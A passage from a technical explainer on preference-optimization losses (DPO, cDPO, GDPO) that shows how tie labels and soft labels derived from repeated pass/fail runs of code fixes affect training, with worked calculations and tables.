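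The treatment of ties also affects how confident the model is about new near-ties. On unseen tied translations, the margins of plain DPO trained only on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 at $\beta$ = 0.1, which means the model was nearly certain that one translation or the other was better. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

Execution pipelines produce many ties, because both candidates often pass. But two passes in single runs don't prove that the candidates are equal, so a tie label needs repeated runs as much as a preference label does. Fix A and fix B, for example, both pass in 78% of single-run comparisons, and labelling these as ties would train the model to treat the fixed pause as equally good.

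### Soft labels and geometric averaging

A soft label $\hat p$ is an estimate of how often the chosen response would win if one repeated the comparison. It runs from 0.5 for a tie to 1 for a certain win. cDPO can use such labels directly, with $1-\hat p$ in place of $\varepsilon$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes a different loss, geometric DPO (GDPO). It replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both, which simplifies to

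$$\ell_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

GDPO is the same as plain DPO when $\hat p$ = 1. When $\hat p$ = 0.5, the margin drops out of the GDPO loss and the pair has no effect on training, whereas cDPO still pulls the margin back to zero, much like a tie label. When $\hat p$ is between 0.5 and 1, cDPO pushes the margin toward a particular value, while GDPO keeps increasing it, but less strongly.

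On six datasets of summaries, conversations and everyday plans, GDPO beat plain DPO by 1.5 to 2.7 points in win rate. cDPO did worse than plain DPO on five of the six. It trailed by the most on a set of plans with no labels of 0.8 or above, where GDPO won 86.9% of comparisons, plain DPO 84.8% and cDPO 68.6%. The researchers suggest that cDPO matches the preference probabilities so closely that a mediocre response can remain the most probable one.

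These soft labels came from the probabilities that PaLM 2-L assigned to its two possible verdicts, not from repeated comparisons. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, as it did in the study's flip experiment.

### From run counts to a soft label

A single human label doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. A pipeline can run both candidates again and estimate this for each pair. Suppose that fix A passes all of ten new runs and fix B passes seven. The calculation is:

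1. Add one pass and one failure to each count, so that a small sample can't produce a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. The estimates are 11/12 for fix A and 8/12 for fix B.
2. Calculate the chance that only fix A passes, 11/12 × 4/12 = 44/144, and the chance that only fix B passes, 8/12 × 1/12 = 8/144.
3. Divide the first by the sum of the two. The soft label is 44/52, or 0.85.

The exact value would be 0.92 with the true pass rates of 0.98 and 0.80. A soft label of 0.85 sets the target margin at 1.7 in cDPO and multiplies the margin by 0.69 in GDPO.

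The counts also answer a different question, which is how likely it is that fix A is truly better. If all pass rates were equally likely beforehand, the answer is 95%. The remaining 5% is an estimate of the flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ for this pair, and FA-DPO could use it instead of a guess based on the text. The two numbers can differ considerably:

| A passes | B passes | Soft label | Chance that A is better |
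|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.94 | 99% |
| 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 92% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the fourth row, more runs would raise the last column towards 100% but leave the soft label near 0.60, because A's true win rate in decisive comparisons is about 60%. The soft label suits a developer who wants the model to learn how much more reliable one program is. The flip probability is enough if the model only needs to learn which program is more reliable.

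Both estimates assume independent runs. They are too confident if most candidates in the pipeline are equal, because the calculation assumes from the start that large differences are likely. They should also exclude the run used to form the pair, because the pipeline picked the chosen candidate for doing better in that run. A developer can check the estimates by rerunning a sample of pairs many times and counting how often the predicted winner stays ahead.

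### When dropping the pair is as good

Soft labels help most with moderately uncertain pairs. The earlier rough measure of a dataset's value, $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, extends to pairs with different flip rates and weights $w_i$:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i(1-2\varepsilon_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It is highest when each weight is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon_i$. Take 600 pairs with a flip rate of 5% and 400 less reliable ones that teach the same thing. The table gives the number of perfectly labelled pairs that would be worth as much:

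| Flip rate of the 400 pairs | Keep all at equal weight | Drop the 400 | Weight by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 336 | 486 | 490 |
| 25% | 548 | 486 | 586 |
| 10% | 740 | 486 | 742 |

If the 400 labels are close to random, dropping them is almost as good as weighting them and far better than keeping them at full weight. If they are mostly right, plain labels are good enough. Weighting brings a noticeable gain only in the middle row, 7% over keeping everything, and it requires reruns to identify the unreliable pairs.

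If a pipeline runs each candidate only once, every pair it forms has one pass and one failure. Every pair therefore gets the same soft label of 0.80, and the method reduces to ordinary label smoothing.
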